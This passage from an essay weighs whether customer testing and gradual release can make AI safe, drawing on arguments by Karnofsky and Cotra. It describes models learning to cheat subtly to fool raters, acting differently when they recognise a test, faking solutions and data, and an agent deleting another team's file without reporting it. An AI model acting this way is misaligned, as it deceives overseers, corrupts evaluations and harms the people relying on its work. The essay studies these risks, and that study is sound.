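Most customers would not have looked that closely, and they choose models by testing them. If a trial affected the model the way peralice's message did, a company that tried it on 50 such tasks would see it cheat three or four times, and then find that it cheated about 17 times in every 50 in regular use.

### Why fixing visible faults may not be enough

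Two essays from 2022 set out reasons to expect problems of this kind, before there was much evidence. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave four reasons why researchers might not be able to tell whether they had made AI safe:

- A model that passes its tests may have learned to behave well or to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky compares it to Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who passed drug tests for years while doping.
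- A model may behave well only while people can correct it. King Lear judged his daughters by how they treated him when he was still in power.
- Today's models may lack the abilities that would make a later model dangerous, so studying them may be like testing a drug for people on mice.
- Nobody has any experience of AI far more capable than people.

More customers would not solve any of these problems. Even a million customers watching a model while people are in charge could not learn for certain how it would behave if people weren't in charge.

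Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained how ordinary training could produce the Armstrong problem. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains one powerful model on many kinds of work by having people rate the results. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People make mistakes when they rate work, so a model will sometimes score higher by misleading them than by being honest.
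2. A model that understands how its training works will therefore do best by aiming for high ratings, whatever that takes.
3. When raters catch a trick and penalise it, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn not to use tricks that raters catch.
4. As people hand the model more authority, they become less able to correct it. It then has less reason to keep up the behaviour that earned it high ratings.

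Cotra assumes that the company is racing its rivals and that it works hard on its models' everyday behaviour without looking for this danger. One would expect roughly the same from a company whose accident research follows its customers' complaints.

When a developer penalises a model for cheating, customers cannot tell whether it has learned to work honestly or to cheat more subtly. Suppose that a model cheats on 100 tasks, 90 times crudely and 10 times subtly, and that people catch only the crude attempts. The developer penalises the model for those 90. If the model learns to do those tasks honestly, it still cheats on 10 tasks, but if it learns to cheat subtly on them, it still cheats on all 100. Complaints fall from 90 to zero in both cases.

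Cotra's argument depends on the model understanding its own training well enough to aim for high ratings, and on subtle cheating being easier to learn than honest work. For many tasks, cheating won't be easier. A programmer who reruns the code on new data will catch a subtle fake about as easily as a crude one, and the easiest way for a capable model to pass thorough tests is to write code that works. The danger is greatest in work that people can't check, such as long research projects.

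In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky imagines a failure that customers don't notice at first. Companies provoke bad answers from their models and penalise them, yet some models still write reports on new algorithms using faked data, and people use the algorithms for a while before they find out. One reader objected that it would be easier for companies to put fixed limits on what a model can output. Fixed limits work well when a bad output is recognisable, as Replit's separation of its databases showed, but no filter can recognise faked data from the report alone.

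### The case for releasing models gradually

Defenders of gradual release think people will see serious problems coming. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, its faults should be milder versions of those in later models, and developers can fix them while the damage is small. Hanson relies on a similar argument when he expects ordinary testing to turn up alignment problems over a decade. OpenAI, which calls the approach iterative deployment, has used similar reasoning to explain why it releases models early and often.

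Gradual release works well for some faults. Suppose a product handles 10 million tasks a day and has a fault that shows up once in 100,000 tasks. If the developer first gives the new version to 1% of its customers, it should see the fault about once a day, with a 95% chance of seeing it at least once within three days. At full release the same fault would cause 100 failures a day. But the trial would not reveal a fault that appears only when a model has more authority than any customer gives it, or one that nobody recognises as a fault.

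The history of cheating partly supports the defenders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fake solutions were an early, nearly harmless version of the cheating that led to the Hugging Face break-in. They gave developers more than a year's warning, but that was not enough to prevent the break-in.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, does not think customer demand will be enough to make AI safe. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), he sees some truth in the view that safety will "take care of itself" because people who use AI for critical work will pay for the safety they need. He writes that "As we move to more agentic models, safety will become critical for utility." But he argues that markets take time to adapt and technical safety work takes time, while AI is improving quickly. Because his objection is about timing, it would apply even if every customer wanted the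 right thing.

The best recent evidence for Barak's point about utility comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that began publishing independent safety comparisons in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios, in which Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which sell agents to businesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

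These differences are big enough for buyers to act on, and buyers could hardly discover them without published rankings. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the results and warns that such cheating is a bad sign for more serious work, which is the inference a buyer needs to make.

It is less clear that buyers caused the differences, since Google also sells to businesses. In the British institute's tests, OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's, and GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for cheating, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. After the Hugging Face break-in, which did not harm OpenAI's customers, the company began training its models to stop when a task is impossible. The timing suggests that a public accident mattered at least as much as demand. Rankings also depend on the test. Gray Swan found Fable 5.2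 and Opus 5.5 equal, while peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, whose advantage came mainly from restraint on tasks that looked like traps.

### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides expect complaints to fall after a developer fixes a visible fault, so a fall in complaints does not show which side is right. They disagree about what happens to faults that the developer's checks do not cover.

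To check whether training has removed cheating or only hidden it, a developer could keep one good measure of cheating out of training altogether, and never use it to reward a model, choose between versions or decide which loopholes to close. If cheating fell by about as much on this measure as on the training measures, the developer would have good reason to think the cheating was gone, but if only the training measures improved, the model would have learned to avoid them. Anthropic's figures for Claude 4 fall somewhere in between, with hidden tests showing about half the improvement that the monitors did, though honest mistakes make the comparison less clear. In Google's accidental experiment, the two kinds of measure moved in opposite directions.

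It is also worth tracking across versions how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Defenders of gradual release would expect this difference to stay small, or to shrink as companies learn to train for consistent behaviour. Karnofsky and Cotra give reasons to expect it to grow as models become more capable. The jump between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 fits their view, but it is one comparison on one task.

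Researchers would need a more expensive experiment to find out whether a fix for customers' complaints also prevents worse behaviour. They would train two copies of a model in the same way, give only one the fix, and test both for sabotage, deception and attacks on other systems. Anthropic's experiments mostly did the reverse, introducing cheating to see what else appeared. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison on a more capable model, since the fix could stop working once a model understands its training better.

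In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a method that could show why a fix works. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* describes how to measure how strongly different pressures in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for good results, make a trait more or less common. Applied to cheating, the method might show whether a penalty favours honest work or better concealment, which researchers now have to guess from the results.

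Most of these experiments require control over a model's training, so only developers can run them. But a customer such as a bank can write its own tests, never share them with its supplier, and mix them into ordinary work. The supplier cannot train against these tests, though they will catch only the kinds of failure that the bank has thought to look for.
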